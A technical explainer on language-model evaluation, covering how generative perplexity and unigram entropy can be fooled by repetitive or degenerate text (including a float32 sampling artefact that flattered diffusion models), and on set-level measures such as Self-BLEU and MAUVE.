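Some of this loss of variety is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained.

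Models in the census also changed most during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, it gave that answer 54% of the time, and later stages barely changed this. Part of the increase comes from learning to answer the question at all. When Parikh directly compared the probabilities of the most popular answers, the base model already ranked the most common one first in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning did not raise that figure, but it did concentrate more probability on the most common answer.

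Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether the examples themselves cause the narrowing. They fine-tuned a base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned time or used a river. The model still preferred to call time a river. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not make it write about sandwiches, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used the river. The model needed five to seven copies of the example to learn the new comparison. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences that the base model already has. The experiment covered only five topics and one base model, but it fits the census. Even given both results, the base model's output could still be more varied than the chat model's, since a model's most likely choice can have a modest probability.

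Held-out perplexity can help detect this change if the evaluator also measures a model's perplexity on its own output. If a model matched the distribution of human text exactly, the two perplexities would be equal, because both would reflect the entropy of that distribution. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for seven open models before and after instruction tuning, using human turns from five sets of conversations. The base models had similar perplexities on both kinds of text, but the tuned models had very low perplexities on their own output and much higher perplexities on human text.

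The low figures are clearer evidence of narrowing, because the average surprisal of a model's own unadjusted samples estimates its entropy. The high figures may partly reflect the difference between an assistant's style and the way users write.

This comparison detects a model whose writing has become more predictable throughout. It would barely detect the model that writes A documents 99% of the time. If both kinds of document are equally hard to predict once the kind is clear, that model's surprisal is on average 2.25 nats higher on a human document than on one of its own. Over 1,000 tokens, the two perplexities would differ by 0.23%.

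## Generative perplexity: scoring a model's own text with a second model

Researchers can compare a model's perplexity on human text and on its own output only if the model can compute the probability of any given text. Diffusion language models usually can't, so researchers use a second model to score the generated text.

### Why diffusion models lack an exact perplexity

A left-to-right model can generate a text in only one order, and the text's probability is the product of the token probabilities in that order. A masked diffusion model, the most common kind of diffusion model, starts with a row of placeholders called masks and replaces them with tokens in random order, so it can generate the same text in many ways. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that with enough steps this is equivalent to filling in one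 token at a time in random order. A text of 1,024 tokens has more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ such orders, and its exact probability is an average over all of them. Other diffusion models work with continuous numbers and convert them to tokens at the end. Franca and Tong explain that for these models, the exact probability is an integral over all the numbers that convert to the same text.

Researchers can compute an upper bound on the surprisal instead. For a masked model, the bound averages the surprisals of the different orders, whereas the true surprisal is the logarithm of the averaged probability. The bound is never lower than the true surprisal, but how much higher it is depends on the model. Here are two invented models and a text of two tokens, which has two possible orders:

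| | Probability by first order | Probability by second order | True surprisal | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Model B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2.25 bits | 2.25 bits |

Model A predicts the text better, but model B's bound is lower. *Open CDLM* proves more generally that, for diffusion models with continuous numbers, two reported bounds don't determine which model has the better likelihood. Slack of 0.1 nats per token in the bound raises the reported perplexity by 10.5%. For some models, an evaluator can lower the reported figure by changing only a noise setting used in the evaluation. A lower reported figure can therefore mean a better model, a tighter bound or both.

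If the upper bound on a diffusion model's perplexity is below the exact perplexity of a left-to-right model on the same text, the diffusion model predicts that text better. If the bound is higher, either model could be better. Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023), in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, reported both cases for their diffusion model SEDD. On WikiText-2, its perplexity was at most 41.84, compared with 42.43 for a GPT-2 model of similar size. On LM1B, a corpus of news sentences, it was at most 32.79, compared with 31.98 for a left-to-right model.

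The safe comparison also requires a bound that includes every term. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of at most 7.65 for its best diffusion model and exactly 20.49 for a left-to-right model trained on the same amount of text. The bound consists of the training loss plus a constant that training can't change. Omitting the constant doesn't affect training, but it would invalidate this comparison, so a reader has to check that the reported figure includes it.

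### From held-out to generative perplexity

Franca and Tong describe generative perplexity as held-out perplexity with two substitutions. Held-out perplexity averages −log G(x) over human texts, where G(x) is the probability that the generator produces text x. Nobody can compute G(x) for a diffusion model, so the first substitution swaps the roles and averages −log P(x) over the generator's texts, where P is the distribution of human text. Nobody knows P either, so the second substitution replaces it with R, the distribution of the scorer, a left-to-right model that can compute the probability of any text.

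The procedure has three steps:

1. The generator writes a set of texts, usually without a prompt and often 1,024 tokens long.
2. The scorer, usually GPT-2 Large, gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it.
3. The evaluator averages the surprisals and takes the exponential.

Generative perplexity requires only the generated texts, so it works for any generator. Researchers were using it before they settled on GPT-2 Large as the scoring model. *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (2022) followed two earlier papers in scoring samples with a left-to-right model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers found that the score agreed well with their own impressions of quality, as long as the texts used a varied enough vocabulary. Lou and colleagues then used GPT-2 Large to compare SEDD with GPT-2. They chose generative perplexity because most other measures of text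 quality were designed for continuations of a prompt. According to *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026), GPT-2 Large became the standard because researchers usually train small diffusion models on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2.

Papers differ in how they average over texts. Pynadath and colleagues define the score by averaging the surprisal over all generated texts before taking the exponential, but *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) computes a perplexity for each text and averages those, which gives a higher figure whenever texts of the same length differ in perplexity. The score for real text also depends on which reference texts are chosen. OpenWebText passages score 17.1 in Franca and Tong's benchmark and 15.14 in *Open CDLM*, although both use GPT-2 Large.

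### Why less varied output scores better

For any text x, the scorer's surprisal splits into two parts:

−log R(x) = −log G(x) + log [G(x) / R(x)]

Averaged over the generator's own texts, the first part is the generator's entropy H(G) and the second is its KL divergence from the scorer, D(G‖R). With L tokens per text, this gives

log(generative perplexity) = [H(G) + D(G‖R)] / L

H(G) depends on the generator, unlike the entropy term in held-out perplexity. Pynadath and colleagues point out that if the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by δ nats per token, generative perplexity falls by a factor of e^δ. A drop of 0.1 nats would lower a score of 40 to 36.2, even though the generator would be no closer to the scorer.

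A small example shows both terms at work. Suppose that only three texts exist, each one token long, and that the scorer gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Four generators would get these results, in bits:

| Generator | Probabilities of the three texts | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 | 0.08 | 1.67 |
| Copy of the scorer | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
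| Scorer at a temperature of 0.5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| First text only | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The even generator and the low-temperature one have the same divergence from the scorer, but the low-temperature one scores better because its output is less varied. The generator that always writes the same text has by far the largest divergence and the best score.

Franca and Tong prove that this holds for every scorer. The total in the last column is a weighted average of the scorer's surprisals, where the weights are the generator's probabilities. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, which is the surprisal of x*, the text that the scorer considers most probable. So for any generator,

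H(G) + D(G‖R) ≥ −log R(x*)

A generator that always writes x* reaches this minimum. A perfect copy of the scorer has no divergence, but its total is H(R), the average surprisal of the texts that the scorer itself would write. H(R) is higher than the minimum unless those texts are all equally probable. If a generator starts as a perfect copy and writes x* more and more often, its score keeps improving.

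A better scorer wouldn't solve the problem, because the measure averages the scores of separate texts, so "copying the best-graded output never costs anything" (*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, 2026). Even if R were exactly the distribution of human text, a generator that repeated a single well-scored text forever would beat one that reproduced human writing perfectly.

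The divergence term gives little protection because it averages over what the generator writes, not what it leaves out. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of all human documents are of kind A and half of kind B, that the scorer assigns each kind a probability of one half, and that both kinds are equally hard to predict. If a generator writes perfect A documents and never a B document, its held-out perplexity is infinite. But its generative perplexity is the same as that of a generator that writes both kinds perfectly, because its divergence is higher by ln 2 per document and its entropy is lower by the same amount. If A documents were easier to predict, dropping B would improve the score.

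Subtracting the generator's entropy would leave only the divergence, but nobody can estimate that entropy from a realistic number of samples. In a set of 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens each, nearly every text is usually unique. The simplest estimate is then log 1,024, or 6.9 nats per text, whether the generator can write thousands of different texts or billions. Franca and Tong also note that the corrected score would still not penalise a generator for missing whole kinds of text.

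### Human text is not the most probable text

The proof doesn't show what highly probable texts look like. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had already found, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that such texts are mostly dull and repetitive, so low generative perplexity need not mean good prose. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several sampling procedures. GPT-2 Large also scored the continuations, so no second model was involved.

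| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Text from greedy decoding and beam search had a perplexity about eight times lower than human writing. In one example, beam search continued a report about stranded whales by repeating that their number had increased by more than 50 per cent. Holtzman and colleagues also found that such loops persist because each time a phrase recurs, the model gives the next repetition a higher probability. This held for most of the phrases they tried, even random ones. *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*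 (2025) notes the same weakness in GPT-2 Large as a scorer, which Wang and colleagues had already shown in their experiment with repeated endings.

Holtzman and colleagues suggested that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious. Another reason is purely statistical and would apply even to a perfect model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable series of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, with a perplexity of 1.67 per toss. That series would practically never occur, and a typical one contains about 400 tails and has a perplexity of about 1.96. Similarly, a long text that always uses the most predictable next word is nothing like a typical text.

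The researchers therefore recommended aiming for a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible one. Their own method, nucleus sampling, came closest. At each position, it samples from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, in this case 95%. Text sampled from the full distribution had higher perplexity than human text because the model sometimes picked very unlikely tokens, after which the text became incoherent. Generative perplexity can therefore indicate a real problem when it is high, even though a low value is not a sign of quality.

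### How a rounding error flattered diffusion models

Lou and colleagues warned that anyone could "hack" generative perplexity by adjusting the sampling, for example by lowering the temperature, so they compared SEDD and GPT-2 without any such adjustment. When SEDD used 2,048 sampling steps, its generative perplexity was six to eight times lower than GPT-2's.

*Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling* (2024) found that SEDD's output was less diverse than GPT-2's and became more repetitive with more sampling steps, even though more steps should bring the output closer to what the model has learned. When Zheng and colleagues used around 50,000 steps, generative perplexity fell below 15, which is lower than real web text scores in later benchmarks. But one of the generated texts contained the words "From lane lane lane lane".

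They traced the cause to the way computers store numbers. To choose a token at random, the software adds a random number g to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum. The number g comes from a number u, drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

g = −log(−log u)

If the arithmetic is exact, this picks each token with its own probability. But the largest number below 1 that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 0.99999994, so g cannot exceed 16.6. In the 64-bit format, the limit is 36.7.

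A limit of 16.6 on g distorts sampling in masked diffusion, even though g would exceed it only once in about 17 million draws. At every step, the sampler either picks a token from the vocabulary for each masked position or leaves the position masked. In the first of 50,000 steps, the probability of staying masked is 49,999 in 50,000. A token with a model probability of 0.1% then has a chance of only 2 in 100 million, so it needs an exceptionally large g to be picked. By a rough calculation, the limit means that this token is picked only about a twentieth as often as it should be, while a token with a model probability of 50% loses less than 1% of its chances. Rare tokens therefore nearly vanish, much as they would at a low temperature. With more steps, the chance per step shrinks and the distortion grows. The error also changes the order in which positions are unmasked, which reduces variety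 further.

Zheng and colleagues confirmed the explanation by changing only the random numbers. For the last row below, they used 64-bit numbers but artificially imposed the 32-bit limit. Unigram entropy, which many papers now report alongside generative perplexity, measures how evenly each text's tokens are spread over token types.

| Random numbers | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
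| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit | 28.64 | 5.12 |

Each row comes from only eight texts, but the difference is fourfold, and the artificial limit reproduces it almost exactly. With correct sampling, the masked diffusion models that Zheng and colleagues tested had generative perplexities of around 100, compared with less than 40 for a left-to-right model with the same architecture and training setup. Franca and Tong later got similar figures: 110.0 for SEDD and 110.5 for MDLM, both masked models, and 35.3 for a left-to-right model.

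The earlier lead of diffusion models in generative perplexity was therefore an artefact, and the more faithful sampler got the worse score. This doesn't prove that left-to-right models write better text by the same margin. The scorer is also a left-to-right model, and Zheng and colleagues concede that text may inherently favour such models. Later papers, including those by Zekri and colleagues, have adopted 64-bit sampling.

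Even when generative perplexity is calculated correctly, the comparison can change with the temperature researchers choose. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models at several temperatures, mostly between 0.9 and 1. These small changes reversed the ranking by generative perplexity, and none of the settings produced obviously degenerate text.

### Good scores without a trained model

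To find out how little a generator needs for a good score, Franca and Tong built four that involve no training at all. They use only counts of tokens and phrases from the training corpus, and they never consult the scorer:

- **Top-k** draws every token independently from the k most common tokens, in proportion to their frequency.
- **Mirror-k** fills the first half of a text in the same way and then copies it to make the second half.
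- **Periodic-k** lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is long enough. It writes the same text every time.
- **Phrase bank-m** strings together random five-token phrases from the m most common ones.

They compared 1,024 texts from each of these with the same number from published diffusion models. The texts were 1,024 tokens long for OpenWebText and 128 tokens long for LM1B. The settings differ slightly between the two corpora:

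| Source of the text | OpenWebText | LM1B |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 56.9 |
| Best trained diffusion model | 19.3 | 72.1 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 108.8 |
| Periodic (k = 400; 64) | 19.6 | 29.4 |
| Mirror (k = 5,000) | 40.8 | 62.0 |
| Phrase bank (m = 5,000; 1,000) | 60.7 | 79.4 |
| Top-k (k = 64; 32) | 99.9 | 75.0 |

On OpenWebText, Periodic-400 scored better than every trained model except CoBit-M, although Periodic-400's text begins ", the. to of and a in that" and continues this way to the end. Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote readable sentences about computer viruses that steal passwords but scored slightly worse than Periodic-400, at 20.7. Even Top-64, which produces a random jumble of common words, scored better than MDLM and SEDD.

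The results on LM1B are more extreme. Periodic-64 and Mirror both beat every trained model, and Periodic-64's perplexity was about half that of real text. Real text scores poorly there partly because the corpus's creators shuffled its sentences, as Pynadath and colleagues explain. A real passage therefore jumps from one news story to another, and the scorer can't use the previous sentence to predict the next.

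Periodic-400's score probably comes from copying. Its list is 400 tokens long, so 624 of the 1,024 tokens in each text repeat earlier ones in the same order. If GPT-2 Large predicted all those copies perfectly, the whole text would score 19.6 even with a perplexity of about 2,000 on the first pass through the list. Shorter lists leave more room for copies, and they score better. Franca and Tong tried a range of list lengths, and some scored between 4.73 and 7.14 with unigram entropies in the same range as those of the trained models. They fixed the 400-token version before running the benchmark, so they didn't choose it for its score.

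The decomposition shows why the comparison with Plaid is misleading. Periodic-400 always writes the same text, so its entropy is zero and its whole score of 2.98 nats per token is divergence from the scorer, the quantity that is supposed to reveal unnatural text. Plaid's score of 3.03 nats is the sum of entropy and divergence in unknown proportions, so a generator with no variety can score almost the same as one with a great deal.

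The rounding error had a similar effect on real models, and researchers relied on the resulting scores in published comparisons, so the problem is not limited to a contrived model that recites a word list. Aiming for the perplexity of human text, as Holtzman and colleagues recommended, would not exclude the word list either, since Periodic-400 is closer to the human score on OpenWebText than Plaid is.

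## Why adding an entropy score does not reveal repeated outputs

Researchers know that repetitive text gets a good generative perplexity, so many papers on diffusion models report unigram entropy next to it. For a single text,

unigram entropy = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where p(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are w. Researchers compute this for each generated text and average the results. If a model gets a low perplexity by repeating a few words, its entropy should be low too, and readers can discount the perplexity.

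Here are two strings of eight tokens, counting each word as one token:

- "rain rain rain rain rain rain go away" has shares of 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives 0.74 nats.
- "the old dog slept by the back door" has one word with a share of 2/8 and six with 1/8, which gives 1.91 nats.

Like perplexity, the exponential of the entropy can be read as a number of equally likely words. The first string is as varied as one that uses 2.1 words equally often, and the second as one that uses 6.7. Entropy depends only on how often each word occurs, so shuffling the words doesn't change it. Pynadath and colleagues measured an average entropy of 5.43 nats in passages from OpenWebText, equivalent to about 230 equally common tokens. The range within one standard deviation of that average is 5.21 to 5.66 nats.

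### What unigram entropy catches

Unigram entropy is good at detecting loops within a text. In *RangeSWA*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) had diffusion models write texts longer than the 1,024-token sequences they were trained on. At about 8,000 tokens, one unmodified model had a generative perplexity of 1.36, which would suggest almost perfect text. But its unigram entropy was 0.94 nats, equivalent to using fewer than three tokens equally often. Guo and colleagues flag any result with an average entropy below 5.

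An entropy score also reveals less obvious ways to lower perplexity artificially. *Open CDLM* reports that doubling the spaces in real passages lowered their generative perplexity from 25.96 to 14.31, presumably because the extra spaces are easy to predict. This change is detectable because it also lowered their entropy, from 4.28 to 3.19 nats.

Those passages had only 128 tokens, so even the unaltered ones had an entropy below 5 nats. Longer texts use more token types, which makes a fixed threshold easier to pass. With Guo and colleagues' proposed method, one model's entropy rose from 5.20 nats at 1,024 tokens to 6.21 at about 8,000. At that length, a text could repeat one varied passage eight times and still pass a threshold of 5.

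### Collections that pass the check

Unigram entropy can't detect a generator that writes the same varied text every time, because the average over 512 copies of a text is that text's own entropy. Periodic-400, the generator that always outputs the same list of common tokens, has an entropy of 5.93 nats, the highest in the benchmark by Franca and Tong. Real web text has 5.48.

Periodic-400 writes gibberish, so anyone who read a sample would reject it. *Open CDLM* shows that readable text can also pass the check. It describes five collections made from OpenWebText passages, each with 512 texts of 1,024 tokens:

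- **Copied:** one passage, 512 times.
- **Repeated:** 512 different texts, each of which starts again from the beginning after 511 tokens.
- **Stitched:** texts joined from unrelated fragments of about 256 tokens, all from passages that the scorer finds easy to predict. One jumps from Android development to professional football.
- **Template:** one article in 512 versions with different names and numbers. The versions are identical at 986 of the 1,024 positions.
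- **Mixed:** 205 repeated texts and 307 texts stitched from randomly chosen passages.

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| Copied | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| Repeated | 4.63 | 5.264 |
| Stitched | 11.51 | 5.596 |
| Template | 5.54 | 5.242 |
| Mixed | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The template figures come from a version with 1,024 texts, where real text scored almost the same as in the first row. All five collections have a better perplexity than real text, and none has an entropy near 5. The copied and stitched collections score better than real text on both measures.

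The copied passage scores so well because the researchers selected it from 512 candidates, taking the one with the lowest perplexity among those with above-average entropy. Its entropy of 5.735 is slightly above the usual range for real text, so an upper limit on entropy might have caught it. But that limit would not catch copies of a passage with ordinary entropy.

Repeating half a text hardly lowers its entropy because copying leaves each token's share of the text unchanged. The small drop occurs because a passage of 511 tokens contains fewer distinct tokens than one of 1,024. In the mixed collection, the repeated texts have an entropy of 5.118 and the stitched texts 5.650, which offset each other to give a weighted average within 0.01 of real text. Perplexity separates the two groups. The repeated texts, at 4.14, are far too predictable, while the stitched texts, at 22.16, are less predictable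 than real text.

A second experiment, which did not depend on choosing a favourable passage, kept only the first 64 of 512 real 128-token passages and repeated each one eight times. This removed seven eighths of the distinct texts, but perplexity only fell from 25.96 to 25.69 and entropy from 4.275 to 4.273.

These collections are all artificial, so they don't show how often trained models behave this way, but at least one model does to some extent. CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity of the trained models in Franca and Tong's benchmark, and its entropy of 5.39 is normal, but its texts are unusually alike. Its self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the texts in a set share, is 0.545, compared with 0.05 for real text. A score of 1 means that all the texts are identical.

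### The best trade-off needs only two texts

Amin, Yin and Khanna proved in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* that this weakness affects any two per-sample measures. If a generator writes text x with probability G(x), its average on a score f is

average score = Σ G(x) f(x)

Average unigram entropy is linear in the generator, so a program that uses each of two generators half the time scores exactly halfway between them. The same is true of the logarithm of generative perplexity, as long as all texts have the same length.

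The proof can be pictured as a board with one pin for every possible text. A pin's horizontal position is the text's surprisal per token under the scorer, and its height is the text's unigram entropy. A generator distributes weight over the pins, and its two average scores are the coordinates of the centre of mass. If a rubber band is stretched around all the pins, the centre of mass can be anywhere inside the band or on it, but never outside.

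The best trade-offs lie on the upper left part of the band, where a generator can't reduce surprisal without also losing entropy. The band runs straight from pin to pin, so a generator can reach any point on it by writing only the two texts that the pins on either side represent, in the right proportion.

Suppose we plot every possible text by its surprisal and entropy, and two texts are neighbouring corners on the low-surprisal side of the convex hull. The first has a surprisal of 1.2 nats per token and an entropy of 5.2, and the second has a surprisal of 2.0 and an entropy of 5.8. A researcher wants the lowest perplexity with an average entropy of at least 5.4. A generator achieves this by writing the first text two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time. Its perplexity is about 4.3, and no generator can do better.

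A generator that reproduced human writing perfectly would spread its probability over an enormous number of texts, so its average scores would almost certainly fall inside the range of achievable combinations, not at the edge. That leaves room to improve both scores, and some generator that produces only two texts does better on both. Generative perplexity alone favours a generator that repeats a single text, and adding the entropy score raises the number of texts only to two.

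The theorem doesn't establish whether training produces models with misleading scores, but Amin and colleagues found that it can. They compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a model designed to generate text in fewer steps. With 64 steps and standard sampling, MDLM's perplexity was 3.8 times that of DiDi-Instruct. DiDi-Instruct's entropy was 5.37, close to that of real text, so it passed the usual check. Yet a language model that read the outputs in groups of eight rated MDLM's slightly higher for quality and much higher for variety. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences.

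Entropy can also fall without a loss of variety. When Amin and colleagues sampled MDLM at a temperature of 0.9 with 32-bit random numbers, its entropy at 64 steps fell from 5.71 to 5.27. The judge's ratings out of 10 rose from 8.28 to 8.79 for variety and from 4.69 to 5.00 for quality. Both ratings also rose at the other three step counts. One likely reason is that the original entropy was higher than that of real text, and some of the excess came from out-of-place words. Ratings from four other language models mostly agreed with the judge's, but nobody has thoroughly checked the judge's ratings against those of people.

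### Three texts can match any pair of averages

Aiming for the scores of real text instead of the best possible scores does not avoid this problem. *Open CDLM* proves that for any collection of equal-length texts, however large, some generator that writes at most three of those texts has exactly the same generative perplexity and average unigram entropy. A generator that repeats three web pages in the right proportions could therefore match real text's perplexity of 15.14 and entropy of 5.443.

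On the pin board, this means that every point inside the rubber band also lies inside or on the edge of a triangle formed by three of the pins. The proof removes texts one at a time. The weights only have to sum to 1 and give the right average for each of the two scores, which makes three conditions. With four or more texts, there is always a way to shift weight between them until one text's weight reaches zero while preserving all three conditions. The same step then repeats with the remaining texts until no more than three are left.

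The three texts may need to appear in proportions that a finite sample can only approximate, but a larger sample can make the approximation as close as needed. If the texts differ in length, average length must also be matched, which takes at most one more text. The same reasoning applies to other per-sample measures. Ten averages, including ratings of grammar or factual accuracy, can be matched with at most eleven texts.

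Replacing GPT-2 Large with a better scorer would change the scores, but both proofs hold whatever the scores are. Generating more samples would make the two averages more precise, but they still wouldn't indicate how many different texts there are. Even a perfect human judge would miss repeated outputs if the judge rated each text separately and the ratings were then averaged.

### Comparing models at the same entropy

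Pynadath and colleagues propose keeping both scores but replacing the single pair with a curve. A researcher generates texts at several temperatures, plots perplexity against unigram entropy for each, and compares models where their entropies match. The justification comes from the decomposition of generative perplexity, rearranged for texts of L tokens:

D(G‖R) = L × log(generative perplexity) − H(G)

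If two generators have the same perplexity, the one with the higher entropy H(G) is closer to the scorer. If they have the same entropy, the one with the lower perplexity is closer. When one generator has a lower perplexity and the other a higher entropy, a single pair of scores can't show which is closer.

The curves show why small temperature changes had reversed the ranking of the three diffusion models that Pynadath and colleagues tested. Each ranking compared the same models at different points on their curves. No model was best overall, since Duo had the lowest perplexity at the average entropy of real text, while CANDI had the highest entropy at the perplexity of real text.

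For all three models, the curves after 50,000 training steps were close to those after a million. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that models this small may stop improving early, or that generative perplexity may not reflect the improvement.

The main weakness is that H(G) is the entropy over whole texts, which nobody can measure, so the curves use unigram entropy instead. This works only if the two rank generators in the same order, an assumption that Pynadath and colleagues state openly. It can fail completely. Here are three generators that write texts of three words, using only "red", "green" and "blue":

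| Generator | Unigram entropy | Position-wise entropy | Entropy over whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "red green blue" | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one colour and writes it three times | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Picks each word independently | 0.67 | 1.10 | 3.30 |

The generator with the highest unigram entropy is the only one whose outputs do not vary. Pynadath and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that unigram entropy approximates the average uncertainty at each position, which limits the entropy over whole texts. This argument is reasonable if the token counts are pooled across all the texts. But the reported measure counts tokens within each text, so it does not measure whether the next text will be different.

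The curves are therefore useful for comparing models that are known to produce different texts each time. They can't show that a model does so, because generators that alternate between two texts have the best possible curve, by the two-text theorem.

### Measuring entropy position by position

Position-wise entropy, the middle column of the table, compares texts with each other. For each position, a researcher collects the tokens that appear there across all the generated texts and computes their entropy, then averages over positions. If all the texts are identical, each position contains the same token in every text and the result is zero. This measure makes the repetition in Periodic-400 obvious, and Franca and Tong recommend reporting it together with unigram entropy.

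It would expose the template collection as well. Only 38 of the 1,024 positions vary, and with 512 texts the entropy at any one position can't exceed log 512, or 6.24 nats. The average over all positions is therefore at most 0.23 nats.

Position-wise entropy also has a known relationship to the entropy over whole texts:

H(G) = L × (position-wise entropy) − (total correlation)

Total correlation measures how strongly the tokens at different positions depend on each other, and it is never negative. A generator with low position-wise entropy must therefore have little variety, but one with high position-wise entropy may also have little. In the table, the second and third generators have the same position-wise entropy, although one can write three texts and the other 27. Unlike H(G), position-wise entropy can be estimated from a sample of ordinary size. Small samples miss rare tokens, however,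 so comparisons are fair only between samples of the same size.

Franca and Tong also tried correcting generative perplexity by dividing it by the exponential of the position-wise entropy. Periodic-400 has zero position-wise entropy, so its score stays at 19.6, while the scores of varied generators fall sharply. This correction removes the reward for writing the same text every time.

The correction fails for Mirror, the untrained generator that fills half a text with random common tokens and then copies that half. Its position-wise entropy is the same as if it had drawn every token independently, but its entropy over whole texts is half as high. The copying lowers perplexity without reducing the correction, so Mirror gets a better corrected score than any trained diffusion model in the benchmark. Subtracting total correlation from the score would reward any dependence between positions,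 whether from grammar or from copying.

With a small change, even the copied passage could escape detection by an entropy score. Suppose a generator always writes the same 1,024 tokens but starts at a random point and continues from the beginning when it reaches the end. Over many texts, every token of the passage appears equally often at each position, so position-wise entropy equals the passage's unigram entropy of 5.735 nats. A reader would notice after two or three samples that they were all the same article. Detecting this automatically requires comparing the content of whole texts, as GroupEval and Kernel Text Discrepancy do.

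## Measures that compare whole sets of texts

A per-sample measure gives a good text the same credit on its hundredth appearance as on its first. To notice the repetition, an evaluator has to look at more than one text at a time, for instance by comparing every output with every other. If s(x, y) is the similarity of two texts, and identical texts have a similarity of 1, two independent outputs of a generator have an average similarity of

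Σ Σ G(x) G(y) s(x, y)

The generator's probabilities now appear twice in the score. If it writes one text half the time, a quarter of all pairs consist of two copies of that text. If it always writes that text, every pair does, and the average is 1. The proof that two texts are always enough no longer applies, because it applies only to scores in which G appears once.

A measure of variety that compares outputs only with each other gives random words a high score. Many measures therefore compare the outputs with human texts. They have to treat the outputs as a set, because rating how close each output is to human writing and then averaging the ratings is still a per-sample measure.

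### Shared phrases, token counts and human ratings

Self-BLEU is an early measure of variety. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, and Self-BLEU uses a generator's other outputs as the references. Franca and Tong compute it for pairs of texts in a set, with sequences of two to four words, and average the results. Self-BLEU showed that CoBit-M's output was repetitive, but it measures only wording. A generator that told the same story in different words each time would score as varied. Mirror, the untrained generator that writes random common words and then copies them, scores 0.053, almost the same as real text.

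*Open CDLM* reports a check that takes even less computation. It computes the unigram entropy of all the texts' tokens pooled together, then subtracts the average unigram entropy of the individual texts. The difference is 2.08 nats for real web text, 0.21 for the 1,024 versions of one article and 0 for exact copies. It would also be 0 for the passage that starts at a random point each time, because every output has the same token counts. But the mixture of repetitive and stitched texts passes the check, with a difference of 2.09 nats, almost the same as real web text.

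Hashimoto and colleagues used HUSE, a classifier-based method, to show how much a lower temperature reduces variety. HUSE requires human ratings, which are expensive, and the model's own probability for each sentence, which diffusion models usually can't provide.

### MAUVE

Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021, and it has become the best-known measure of this kind. It needs only a set of generated texts and a set of human texts:

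1. GPT-2 Large converts each text into features, a list of numbers taken from the network's internal state at the last token.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts all the texts into groups with similar features.
3. The evaluator counts what share of the human texts (P) and of the generated texts (Q) falls into each cluster.
4. The evaluator mixes the two sets of shares in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and for each mixture plots exp(−5 D(Q‖R)) against exp(−5 D(P‖R)).

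The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if the shares match exactly and close to 0 if they barely overlap. D(Q‖R) grows when the generator writes texts that people don't, and D(P‖R) grows when it leaves out texts that people write.

Suppose human texts fall evenly into two clusters and a generator only writes texts from one of them. Halfway along the curve, R has 3/4 of its weight on the generator's cluster and 1/4 on the other. The two divergences are then 0.29 and 0.14 nats, which gives the point (0.24, 0.49). A perfect generator would be at (1, 1).

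The experiments in *Open CDLM* with altered sets of 512 web passages, each 128 tokens long, show both what MAUVE catches and what it misses:

| Change to the passages | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.96 | 0.960 |
| 256 passages, each used twice | 25.94 | 0.887 |
| 64 passages, each used eight times | 25.69 | 0.057 |
| Four blocks of each passage reordered | 49.65 | 0.954 |
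| 13 tokens from another text spliced into the middle | 44.25 | 0.958 |
| Spaces doubled | 14.31 | 0.073 |

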